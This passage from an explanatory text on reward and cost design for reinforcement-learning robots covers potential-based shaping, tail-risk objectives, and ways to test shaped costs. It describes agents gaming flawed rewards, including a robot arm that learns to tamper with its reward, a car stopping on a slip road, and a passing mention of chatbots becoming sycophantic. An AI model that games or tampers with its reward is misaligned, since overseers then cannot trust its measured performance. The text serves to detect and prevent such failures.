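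The same thing would happen in the warehouse. Suppose each minute adds 1 to the robot's total cost and each metre it moves closer to its destination subtracts 0.1, with no penalty for moving away. At 60 metres a minute, a circle 10 metres across takes 0.52 minutes and brings the robot about 10 metres closer before taking it away again. Each circle adds 0.52 for time and subtracts 1 for progress, so the robot can keep lowering its total by 0.48 per circle without delivering anything.

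Designers often fix such a hint only partly. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through street images, with hints that began 200 metres from the goal. To stop agents from loitering there, the researchers gave each hint only once per location, and only if the agent was getting closer to the goal. An agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path. The researchers acknowledged this and reported only the rewards for reaching the goal, so the hints couldn't inflate their results.

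In driving research, few designers keep hints separate from the true reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* judged that 13 of the 19 papers it reviewed clearly contained hints and another 2 arguably did. Of the 8 it examined closely among those 13, only two acknowledged using hints, and none said which terms were hints and which measured the true reward, or discussed whether the hints were safe. Most of the 8 also compared their trained cars by measures other than total reward. If one of these cars crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to optimise the reward or the reward itself made crashing worthwhile.

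The hints included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or overlapping a lane boundary. Keeping to the centre of one lane is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. One team that trained cars in a racing game reported that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

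It can be hard to tell a hint from a true cost. In one of the two arguable cases, the answer depends on local traffic law, which may require a car to keep to a particular lane. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at trade-offs. A car that trades fuel against collisions, both true costs, at the right weights ends up better off overall, whereas a car that earns more from a hint at the expense of a true cost ends up worse off.

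### Hints that cancel out

In the bicycle example, a charge for riding away equal to the credit for riding closer would make every circle worth nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this idea. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of the cost still to come. When the robot moves from s to the next state s′, the designer adds

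γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the cost, where γ is the discount. Getting closer lowers the potential, so the added term is a credit, and moving away produces a charge.

Without discounting, the hints over a run of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the hints total −Φ(s₀). The total is the same with a discount, because the discount shrinks both appearances of each potential equally. The robot's route doesn't affect this total, so every policy's expected cost shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking doesn't change.

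Let the potential be the estimated number of minutes left, which is 4 at the warehouse junction. Shaping lowers each total by 4, so an ordinary trip down the aisle goes from 4 to 0, the corridor from 7 to 3, and a collision from 200 to 196. The robot gets a credit of 1 for each minute of progress down the aisle. In the corridor, it may first get a charge for moving away from its destination, but later credits make up for it.

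Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run matters most when the run can end badly. Suppose a car gets a credit of 1 for each metre of progress, as in the CARLA reward described earlier, which is equivalent to using a potential of minus the distance covered. A car that crashes after 500 metres keeps a credit of 500, which is why the crashing car outscored the parked one. If the designer sets the potential of a crash to zero, the last step cancels the 500. The credit must also be cancelled when the car arrives, so the true reward must include the value of a completed trip.

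Leaving out γ is another easy mistake. Suppose the agent uses a discount of 0.99 and the hint is just the change in distance. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving a metre forward and, one step later, a penalty of 1 for moving back, which is discounted to 0.99. Each such pair of moves earns 0.01.

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing about the environment. Any other added term, apart from one that rescales the reward, can make a worse policy score best in some environment. Such a term may still be harmless in a particular building. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change that preserves the best policies of a given task. A designer would have to know the task very well to use this description, while a potential is safe without such knowledge.

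Many programs store an estimate of how well things will go after each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based hints leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential and adding no hints. The potential is therefore a first guess, which experience corrects. A bad guess can't change the best policy, but it can delay learning or stop the robot from trying a good route often enough to find out that it's good.

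### Hints under a risk measure

Ng and colleagues proved their result for expected cost, but it also holds for most of the risk metrics covered so far if every run starts in the same state. The hints then shift every run's total by the same constant, −Φ(s₀). CVaR, VaR, the entropic risk and the mean plus variance are all translation invariant, so they shift by that constant too. In the warehouse, the CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by 4 for both routes, from 7.92 to 3.92 for the aisle and from 7 to 3 for the corridor, so the robot still takes the corridor.

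Most curved functions of the total aren't translation invariant. In the earlier example, adding 10 to the cost of both options reversed the choice of a robot that minimised the average square of its total cost. A hint whose starting potential is −10 would have the same effect. To avoid this, the designer can add Φ(s₀) back to the total before applying the curve.

The designer must also adjust any fixed cost threshold. If the battery dies at a total cost of 20 and the starting potential is 4, it dies at a shaped total of 16. Partway through a run, the correction also depends on the current state. Without discounting, the shaped running total is the true total minus 4 plus the current state's potential. It's simpler to track the true running total and use the hints only for learning.

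Random starting states cause a subtler problem. Suppose half of the robot's runs start at the junction, where the potential is 4, and half start at a distant dock, where the potential is 30 and every route costs 30. The table pools all the runs and uses α = 0.05.

| Measure over all runs | Aisle | Corridor | Route chosen at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true cost | 17.10 | 18.50 | Aisle |
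| Expected shaped cost | 0.10 | 1.50 | Aisle |
| CVaR of true cost | 31.70 | 30.00 | Corridor |
| CVaR of shaped cost | 1.96 | 3.00 | Aisle |

The expected costs all fall by 17, the average potential, so their ranking doesn't change. The CVaR ranking reverses because the hints lower the cost of runs from the dock by 30 and of runs from the junction by only 4. Under the true cost, the worst 5% of runs are trips from the dock and any collisions. Under the shaped cost, trips from the dock have zero cost, and the corridor's extra 3 minutes now count in the tail.

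The problem doesn't arise if the designer computes CVaR separately for each starting state, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) does. If the owner cares about all runs together, the designer can add Φ(s₀) to the cost of the first step, which makes the hints total zero from every start. Nested risk metrics need no such correction if the software puts the hint inside the metric along with the next state's value. With the entropic risk, the hints leave the best policy unchanged even when starts are random, because the robot minimises its risk from each start separately. They can still change which of two imperfect policies ranks higher.

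The per-step charges that Muni and colleagues use for CVaR cancel in the same way. The excess over the budget so far acts as a potential, so the charges add up to the final excess minus the starting excess. The starting excess depends on the initial budget, so Muni and colleagues add it back before comparing budgets. Unlike the potential in an ordinary hint, this one isn't zero at the end, because the final excess is the cost the robot is supposed to minimise.

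### Why tail objectives learn slowly

Even with hints that cancel out, learning with a tail objective is difficult mainly because most runs go unused. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy many times, then adjust it to make the better runs more likely. Every run contributes to that adjustment when the objective is an average, but only the worst 5% do with CVaR at α = 0.05.

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, weight each run according to its rank in the batch. They collected 30 full runs before each adjustment, and at α = 0.05 only one or two of those would count. They also tried a moderately pessimistic metric that gives bad runs more weight without ignoring the good ones. The table shows the weights implied by their formula. A plain average would give every run a weight of 1.

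| Rank of the run | Average | Moderately pessimistic | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the worst (2nd percentile) | 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Among the best (98th percentile) | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |

Zero weights can prevent an untrained agent from learning at all. Suppose an untrained warehouse robot delivers its parcel on one run in ten, at a cost of 4, and runs out of time on the rest, at a cost of 20. The worst 5% of runs all cost 20, so comparing them gives the robot nothing to learn from, and the successful runs it should imitate are ignored. No successful run enters the tail until the robot succeeds more than 95% of the time. Muni and colleagues cite 2022 work by Greenberg and colleagues on this problem, known as "blindness to success".

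Markowitz and colleagues tested their pessimistic metrics on six simulated navigation tasks, with five training runs each. Without a limit on safety costs, the metrics reduced those costs and raised total reward. With a limit, they earned more reward than a risk-neutral objective at the same allowed cost. Sorting the runs made training 13% to 16% slower than a standard algorithm. Their moderate metric satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, so an owner could adopt it as the final objective. However, it is much less cautious than CVaR at 0.05.

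Caution also discourages exploration. An agent that judges actions by their worst outcomes will avoid one that went badly on its first few tries, even if those tries were unlucky. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) make the agent optimistic while it learns. Their method shifts some probability from bad outcomes to good ones when the agent estimates its returns, so actions with little data look attractive enough to try. They proved that the estimates converge when the policy is fixed and its values fit in a table, but the proof does not cover a robot that learns from camera images.

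### Aids that end before deployment

A designer can also use a learning aid that does change the best policy, as long as it is removed by the end of training. One such aid is annealing α, starting near 1, where CVaR is close to the average, and lowering it to the owner's level as the robot improves. In the example with one success in ten, α has to be above 0.9 for the tail to include a success. Once the robot succeeds 99% of the time, α can be 0.05 and the tail will still contain both successes and failures.

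Greenberg and colleagues used a risk curriculum of this kind. Muni and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Mead and colleagues that caps the rewards. In terms of cost, the cap raises every total below some number b to b. With b = 10, the robot's successes score 10 and its failures 20, so the program can tell them apart. Capping the total is equivalent, up to a constant, to minimising the hinge cost with a fixed budget, so the designer still has to move b to the right value before training ends.

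The collision weight can also rise to its true value during training, as Knox and colleagues propose, and the break-even crash rate shows how fast the designer can raise it. If a completed trip scores 10 and a parked car 0, driving beats parking only below these penalties:

| Share of trips on which the current policy crashes | Largest crash penalty at which driving still beats parking |
|---|---|
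| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 million |

If the weight rises faster than the driving improves, the car learns to stay parked. If training stops before the weight reaches its true value, the designer deploys a car trained on a more lenient objective than the owner chose. The last rows also take many simulated trips to reach, since a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips will crash only about three times in 300,000. Annealing gets the car to the point where it can learn from rare crashes, but it doesn't make them more frequent.

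Separating hints from the true cost also makes some trial and error legitimate. Knox and colleagues accept it for hints because hints help solve the problem but don't define it. A designer can adjust a potential or an annealing schedule until the robot learns quickly, and this isn't cost function hacking as long as the true cost stays fixed and the designer judges every version by it.

### Simple and heavily shaped rewards

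Researchers still rely on shaped rewards for hard control tasks. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller with a reward that sums terms for staying upright, matching a target speed and heading, and avoiding large or jerky commands. The paper acknowledges that reward shaping remains an important engineering decision. The penalties on commands keep the controller within what the motors can do, so not all of these terms are hints to speed up learning.

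Some designers arrange their rewards so that the hints and the objective favour the same behaviour, without using a potential. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) rewards the robot at each step for driving, and more at each step for standing in the finish zone, over a run of fixed length. Suppose driving earns at most 1 per step and standing at the finish earns 2, in a run of 1,000 steps. Before discounting, arriving at step 400 earns up to 400 + 1,200 = 1,600, and arriving at step 500 earns up to 1,500. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away has less than 2% of its value, so the driving reward guides the robot early on. This arrangement can still favour a later finish, because the driving reward depends on speed. A shortcut that the robot has to ride slowly, earning 0.5 per step and arriving at step 400, would earn only 1,400, which is less than the 1,500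 for riding a longer route at full reward and arriving at step 500.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a heavily shaped reward with a simple one for driving. The shaped reward, taken from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for staying close to a desired speed, position and orientation, all computed by hand-written rules. The simple reward is the percentage of the route completed at each step. Breaking a soft rule, such as the speed limit, multiplies that reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the episode. Both versions used PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the average driving score over five training runs, on a scale where 100 means completing every route without an infraction. The mini-batch size is the number of samples PPO uses for each update.

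| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (heavily shaped) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with small batches, but with larger ones the Roach agent got stuck not driving on many routes, since a stationary car still earned the rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth the learning signal and so make it harder to escape such traps. Some cars trained with the Roach reward also learned to wait at green lights, because a stationary car earns the full speed reward at a red light, and red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones.

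Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data at once. Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data for the simple reward from 10 million samples to 300 million, with a mini-batch of 16,384, and the score rose from 31 to 64. They report a 42-point lead over Roach with its original settings, which scored 22, but better settings alone had raised Roach to 34. A planner with hand-written rules still scored 73, although it had information about the test scenarios that a real car wouldn't have.

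The evidence is also limited because all the cars received perfect information about their surroundings, the tests took place in towns where the cars had trained, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real car. PPO learns from the summed rewards of whole stretches of driving, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that algorithms that learn step by step may have more trouble with so few hints. The method also needed an extra hint in a second simulator, nuPlan, where runs last 15 seconds even if the car arrives sooner. This hint was a bonus for every step, which gave the car a reason to keep avoiding collisions after it arrived.

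The simple reward also penalizes crashes too lightly. A full route earns 100, and a collision subtracts 1 and ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49 while a parked car scores 0. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined fail the same test. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the car wouldn't learn to stay parked early in training. To match the preferences of an owner who would accept a crash on one trip in 100,000, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. A designer could start with a penalty of 1 and raise it on a schedule like the one above, but the CaRL experiments don't test whether the car would keep improving as the penalty rose.

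## Testing a shaped cost for unintended behaviour

A designer can work out by hand, before training anything, that CaRL's reward gives 49 to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked one. It makes sense to start testing a cost function with the checks that take the least work. The early tests need only the formula and a few invented outcomes, the middle ones need a trained policy, and the last needs thousands of runs.

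### Tests that need no training

One plan dominates another if it costs no more in any outcome and less in at least one, and an objective fails if it ever gives the dominated plan the better score. A tester can check for this by taking the total costs from any batch of runs, adding one unit to the cheapest tenth, and recomputing the score. The added cost is pure waste, so the score should get worse. With a variance penalty it can improve, as in the fuel example. With CVaR it usually stays the same, which is a milder fault that can be fixed by mixing some of the average cost into the objective. If the cost is summed over steps, the tester should also score the two routes from the squaring example, one with five steps of 1 and the other with a single step of 4. The formula fails if the five-step route scores better.

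The next test is to convert every cost from minutes to seconds, convert the parameters to match, and recalculate with the controller running twice as fast. No choice should change. If one does, someone has probably left a parameter such as β in its old unit, or a charge depends on the length of the software's time step.

The next step is to vary the chance and severity of the rare event, as the table does for four objectives. All four fit the warehouse owner's answer that the aisle and the corridor are equally good when the chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000. Each entry is the aisle's score, which is also the highest sure cost the robot would accept to avoid the aisle.

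| Objective | Chance 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Certain | 1 in 2,000, but a collision costs 2,000 instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collision charge of 6,004 | 7 | 64 | 604 | 6,004 | 7 |
| Average plus 0.151 × variance | 7 | 63 | 546 | 200 | 306 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.026 | 7 | 41 | 113 | 200 | 1,708 |
| CVaR, α = 0.033 | 7 | 64 | 200 | 200 | 35 |

A run through the aisle never costs more than 200 in the first four columns, so a robot that would accept a sure cost of 546 or 604 to avoid it fails the dominance test. The score in the variance row also falls from 546 to 200 as a collision goes from unlikely to certain. The fixed charge stays at 7 when collisions become ten times as harmful, because the designer set one number for every collision. CVaR gives the same score to a one-in-ten chance of collision and a certain collision, so a robot using it would have no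 preference between two such aisles.

Some of these results are for the owner to judge. For example, would they pay 35 or 1,708 to avoid a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 2,000? If they would pay 604 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a collision, the formula may be fine and the figure of 200 too low.

### The length of a run and where it starts

A time limit can hide a flaw in a shaped cost. Suppose each minute costs 1, and the designer adds a credit of 1.5 for each minute the robot spends near the delivery bay, to draw it there. The robot now gains 0.5 a minute by waiting. An undelivered parcel costs 20, so with a ten-minute limit the robot waits beside the bay and delivers at the last moment, and a reviewer sees a slow robot that never misses a delivery. Without the limit, it never delivers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example of this kind, in which even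 a small reward for an intermediate goal makes it best, on average, to stay there. The designer can expose the problem by doubling the limit and then removing it. With CVaR, the designer should also recalculate the preferred route for one trip and for a hundred, since it can change.

The starting layout matters as much. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a grid world in which the food and water could be in adjacent or opposite corners. With adjacent corners, 25 of the experts' rewards led to the intended best policy. With opposite corners, the harder layout, only 14 did, so 11 experts had written a reward that worked only on the easier one. Under one of these rewards, the best policy on the harder layout was to keep the agent hungry but not thirsty, because that state earned a reward.

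Some loopholes appear only with a few starting points or goals. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated a robot arm that could tamper with its reward by holding still in one region, as if pressing a button. Random movements were very unlikely to trigger the tampering, but the learning algorithm consistently found it once an episode's target lay inside that region. A designer should therefore spread starts and goals over the whole workspace, including corners that customers rarely use, and look for clusters where the robot behaves differently.

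### Recording the true cost separately

Once a policy is trained, the designer should log its true cost and its shaped cost separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice about task metrics and training reward. A shaped cost that keeps falling while the true cost levels off or rises is a sign of failure. The designer can also check a hint quickly with the alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, who proved that potential-based hints leave it unchanged when all the gambles share the same distribution of starting states. In that case, if the coefficient changes after the designer adds a hint, the hint has changed the objective.

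Reward and fall rate can both miss unintended behaviour. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground. The settings came from a robot that turns at the hips, so they left out a penalty on twisting the waist. The humanoid then twisted its waist to the 45-degree limit on every step. The log had no entry for the waist, and the humanoid earned a higher logged reward than it did under the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

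An average error can also hide a failure. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, fell below 0.25 radians. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the program raised the difficulty at every check, even though the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees and both feet stayed on the floor. Bora recommends checking the largest error and the outcome itself, here whether the foot has left the ground. This evidence comes from one researcher and one simulated robot, but any average can hide a large error in the same way.

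A real improvement in a task can hide a new kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot arm's policy to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to assess whether the robot has done what it was told. They also trained with the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened.

| Change after training, in percentage points | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
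|---|---|---|
| Robometer's reward | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The same thing happened on a physical arm. Over 120 trials for each reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success rose under both rewards, so a designer who logged only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Each kind of failure therefore needs to be logged separately.

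The measure treated as the true one may itself be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained 67 policies on simulated humanoid tasks, and nine of them earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two raters, both from the research team, judged all nine unnatural. In an assistance task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. People judged such tasks poorly from video. Their ratings of whether the robot had done the job correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for the assistance tasks. Force often matters in those tasks and viewers can't see it, so a designer who cares about force has to measure it.

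### Training harder than during tuning

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests that designers typically tune with short training runs and then train the final policy for longer. The deployed policy has therefore had more opportunity to find a flaw in the shaped cost than any policy the designer watched. Designers can test for this by training well past the planned length, with a larger network and with a different algorithm, and plotting both the shaped cost and the true cost. If the shaped cost falls while the true cost rises, the shaped cost is flawed, and stopping training earlier only hides the flaw.

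In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems: motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest a hundred to ten thousand times bigger than the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less of the true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. One traffic reward was based on average speed, although the true aim was short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

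The other four rewards did no such harm as networks grew. But under one of them, in Riverraid, true reward fell when training ran longer, so a designer should vary both network size and training time. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a good correlation in early runs doesn't show that a reward is safe. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions strayed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one problem.

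In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a reward that engineers had tuned for the PPO algorithm. The reward produced a natural gait with PPO, but with their own faster algorithm it produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave a smooth gait, but with those penalties PPO learned slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful. If jerky arm movements are harmful, the true cost should include them whichever algorithm is used. The original reward had looked complete only because training with PPO happened not to produce the jerky gait.

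This study and the drawer experiment show that changing the optimiser or the amount of training can expose a flaw. They do not show that larger networks make it worse, because neither compared small and large networks as Pan and colleagues did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that the gap between score and intent will widen as language models get better at writing rewards.

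Luo and colleagues also explain why a failure can grow alongside success, and their explanation leads to a test the designer can run before training. Many training methods penalise a policy for straying far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × e^(reward / T),

where a smaller T means stronger optimisation. Suppose that success earns 0.6, opening the wrong drawer earns 0.55 and doing nothing useful earns 0.2.

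| Optimisation | Success | Wrong drawer | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| T = 0.3 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| T = 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 5% |
| T = 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Wrong-drawer runs earn less than successes, but they more than double at first because both kinds of run replace runs that earn very little. They decline only after those low-earning runs have gone, so a designer who stops at one training length could see either the rise or the decline. If wrong-drawer runs had earned 0.65, they would have made up 91% of runs in the last row.

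The test sorts runs of the untrained or lightly trained policy by outcome, then compares each bad outcome's average reward with that of the runs it could replace. A bad outcome that scores higher will probably become more common with training. Luo and colleagues report that this prediction held in all nine studies where they tried it. In a block-stacking task, they predicted in advance which of three layouts would go wrong, and in that layout the share of runs that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%.

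Luo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Shapira and colleagues that uses the same formula to explain why training on human ratings makes chatbots more sycophantic.

### Scoring a suspect run against a corrected copy

Knox and colleagues suggest investigating odd behaviour in a trained robot by editing a recorded run as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then scoring both versions with the objective. If the original scores better, the objective probably contains a loophole.

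The warehouse robot learned to reverse down the aisle because its designer penalised every detection by the front sensor. Suppose reversing takes 4.6 minutes and triggers no penalties, while driving forwards takes 4 minutes and triggers 12 penalties of 0.1 each.

| Version | Time | Sensor penalties | Shaped cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run, in reverse | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
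| Corrected copy, forwards | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The shaped cost favours reversing by 0.6 and the true cost favours driving forwards by 0.6. The columns show that the sensor penalty causes this disagreement. If the copy that drives forwards had scored a lower cost under both, the cost wouldn't explain why the robot reverses, and the designer should look for a fault in the training. The edit has to be small, because if the copy also took a better route, the comparison would mix two effects.

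A risk metric complicates this because CVaR can't be estimated from a single run. The designer can instead run both versions through the same thousands of random scenarios, with workers stepping out at the same moments in each, and compare the two sets of totals.

Subtle loopholes are harder to spot because nothing looks badly wrong. Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was e^(−v²/0.25), where v is the error in metres per second, and this barely falls when the error is small. Creeping at 0.05 metres per second loses only 1% of the reward, so the robot earns more overall by creeping if stepping forward makes balance slightly easier. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 × v when the command was to stand still, and the creeping slowed to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

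A designer can also write a program that performs the suspected trick and check how much reward it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for the humanoid benchmark, with one program that hopped facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, which showed that the fault lay in the reward rather than in the training. The same method can confirm a suspected bug in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates faulty rewards from simulator bugs because the first usually need a new reward and the second a corrected environment. In Riverraid, for instance, some of Pan and colleagues' agents found a bug that kept the plane still while the game clock ran on, and earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

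Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that the designers may have already noticed such behaviour and tuned it away. If so, less obvious loopholes may remain.

### How many runs a rare event needs

Suppose a robot makes 3,000 trips down the aisle without a collision. If the chance of a collision on each trip is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. So the trips rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision chances above about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit after n trips without a collision is about 3/n. Showing that the chance of a collision is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trips if there are no collisions, and about 9,500 if there is one.

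Runs without a disaster also don't measure how bad one would be. A disaster that has a cost of a million and happens once in 10,000 trips adds 100 to the expected cost of each trip, but there is a 74% chance that it won't happen in 3,000 runs.

Tail measures need even more data. With 100 runs, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average cost of the five most costly runs. The aisle's true CVaR is 7.92, but 90% of such batches contain no collision and give an estimate of 4, while another 9% contain one collision and give 43.2. No batch of 100 gives an estimate near the true value. With 10,000 runs, the tail contains 500 runs, about ten of them collisions, and the estimate would still wrongly rank the aisle above the corridor about 22% of the time. With 100,000 runs, that falls below 1%.

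A simulator can reduce the number of runs needed by making the rare circumstance happen every time. Suppose a worker is in the aisle on 5% of trips, and the robot hits the worker on 2% of those. The designer would expect three collisions in 3,000 ordinary runs, but 60 in 3,000 runs with a worker always present, which is enough to estimate the 2% fairly well. Multiplying that estimate by 5% gives the overall chance of a collision. The 5% has to come from watching the real aisle, and any error in it carries over to the result.

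Repeating a biased test doesn't remove the bias. Bora reset simulated robots together and pushed them a fixed time later, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push four times as strong from the same side knocked over 50%. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, falls rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47% for walking robots. Training logs can also mislead, because learning programs add random noise to their actions. Bora's log showed the robot's foot reaching over 60% of its target height, but the noise was tipping the robot onto its toe, and without noise the policy never lifted the foot. Evaluation should therefore use the policy exactly as it will run.

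Physical trials are the scarcest kind of test. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each reward, so their estimates of the difference between two failure rates were uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. That was enough trials to detect a large effect but far too few to learn anything about an event that happens once in a thousand trips.

### Why trial and error produces bad costs

Cost function hacking usually results from trial and error, which all eight groups of authors described to Knox and colleagues. Knox and colleagues object that the cost defines the problem, so changing it to help one solution is like moving the target. They also point out that a cost tuned in one setting has unknown effects in others.

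Rare failures make it easier for a robot to pass a test by luck, and each round of tuning and testing gives another chance to do so. Suppose a designer tries ten sets of weights, each producing a robot that collides on 1 trip in 50. Each robot has a 13% chance of completing 100 test trips without a collision. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 76%, and the designer would keep a robot that passed. The designer can guard against this with a final test on runs that were not used for tuning.

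Booth and colleagues tested how well rewards tuned for one learning setting work in others. In their grid world, the agent's goal is to stay fed for as many steps as possible. They trained a simple learning program ten times with each of 5,196 generated rewards, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, and repeated this with different discounts and learning rates. They then ranked the rewards in each setting by how long the agent stayed fed. The rank correlation across settings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. One reward kept the agent fed for an average of 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount of 0.8.

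They then compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts in their study had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to 232,055 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 fed steps with another, and a large gap remained when they repeated the test 30 more times.

In the study, each expert had an hour and tried about four rewards. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked on the easy layout, 15 (68%) overfit. Each of the 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One tried a reward that gave 138,092 fed steps with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that gave 1,031. Almost all the experts (97%) added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain reward for being fed. Most (83%) scored each state by how good it was to be there, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

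The grid world is tiny, most participants were students, and Booth and colleagues chose the threshold for what counted as "much better". But the humanoid that walked well under PPO and badly under another algorithm suggests that the problem extends to realistic robots. Automating the reward-design loop doesn't remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because later revisions mostly adjust weights. It also found that a judge model had scored videos whose camera angle hid the result, a flaw people noticed only on inspection.

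### Legitimate tuning and the design record

Besides tuning hints, Knox and colleagues accept one other kind of trial and error, in which the designer changes the true cost after learning something about the task from watching the robot. If a robot clips a ladder and the owner realises that a falling ladder could injure someone, the cost of hitting ladders should go up. To check such a change, the designer can ask whether the reason for it would still apply to a different robot with a different learning algorithm. The danger of a falling ladder would still apply, but the fact that the change makes this robot take the corridor would not.

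Booth and colleagues advise keeping hints separate from the true cost by defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

A reviewer can check all this only if the designer writes it down. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount, time step and the conditions that end a run. The table shows what such a record might contain for the warehouse robot.

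| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and amounts | A minute costs 1, an undelivered parcel 20, a collision 200 | Whether an outcome is missing, or counted twice, as when a collision cost and a repair bill both include the same dent |
| The owner's answers | Aisle and corridor equal at a collision chance of 1 in 2,000, judged for one trip, and how the owner resolved any conflicting answer | Whether the parameters follow from the answers |
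| Risk objective | The average over the worst 3.3% of single trips, with the remaining budget in the state | Whether the robot behaves the same after a restart |
| Hints and temporary aids | Potential equal to the minutes left, zero at the end of a run | Whether the hints cancel and the aids end before deployment |
| Definition of a run | Time step, discount, time limit, endings, starting points | Whether behaviour changes when these do |
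| Change log | Every version, the reason for it, the algorithm and the training length | How many versions the designer tried, and why each one changed |
| Test results | No collisions in 6,000 fresh runs, true and shaped cost, failures by kind | What the number of runs can and can't rule out |

Cost function hacking shows up in the change log. An entry such as "Raised the collision cost from 3,000 to 3,100, and the robot now takes the corridor" describes the robot's behaviour and gives no evidence about collisions. A better entry is "Raised the collision cost from 200 to 260 after six months of repair bills", because the owner can check the reason and it would hold for any robot in the building.
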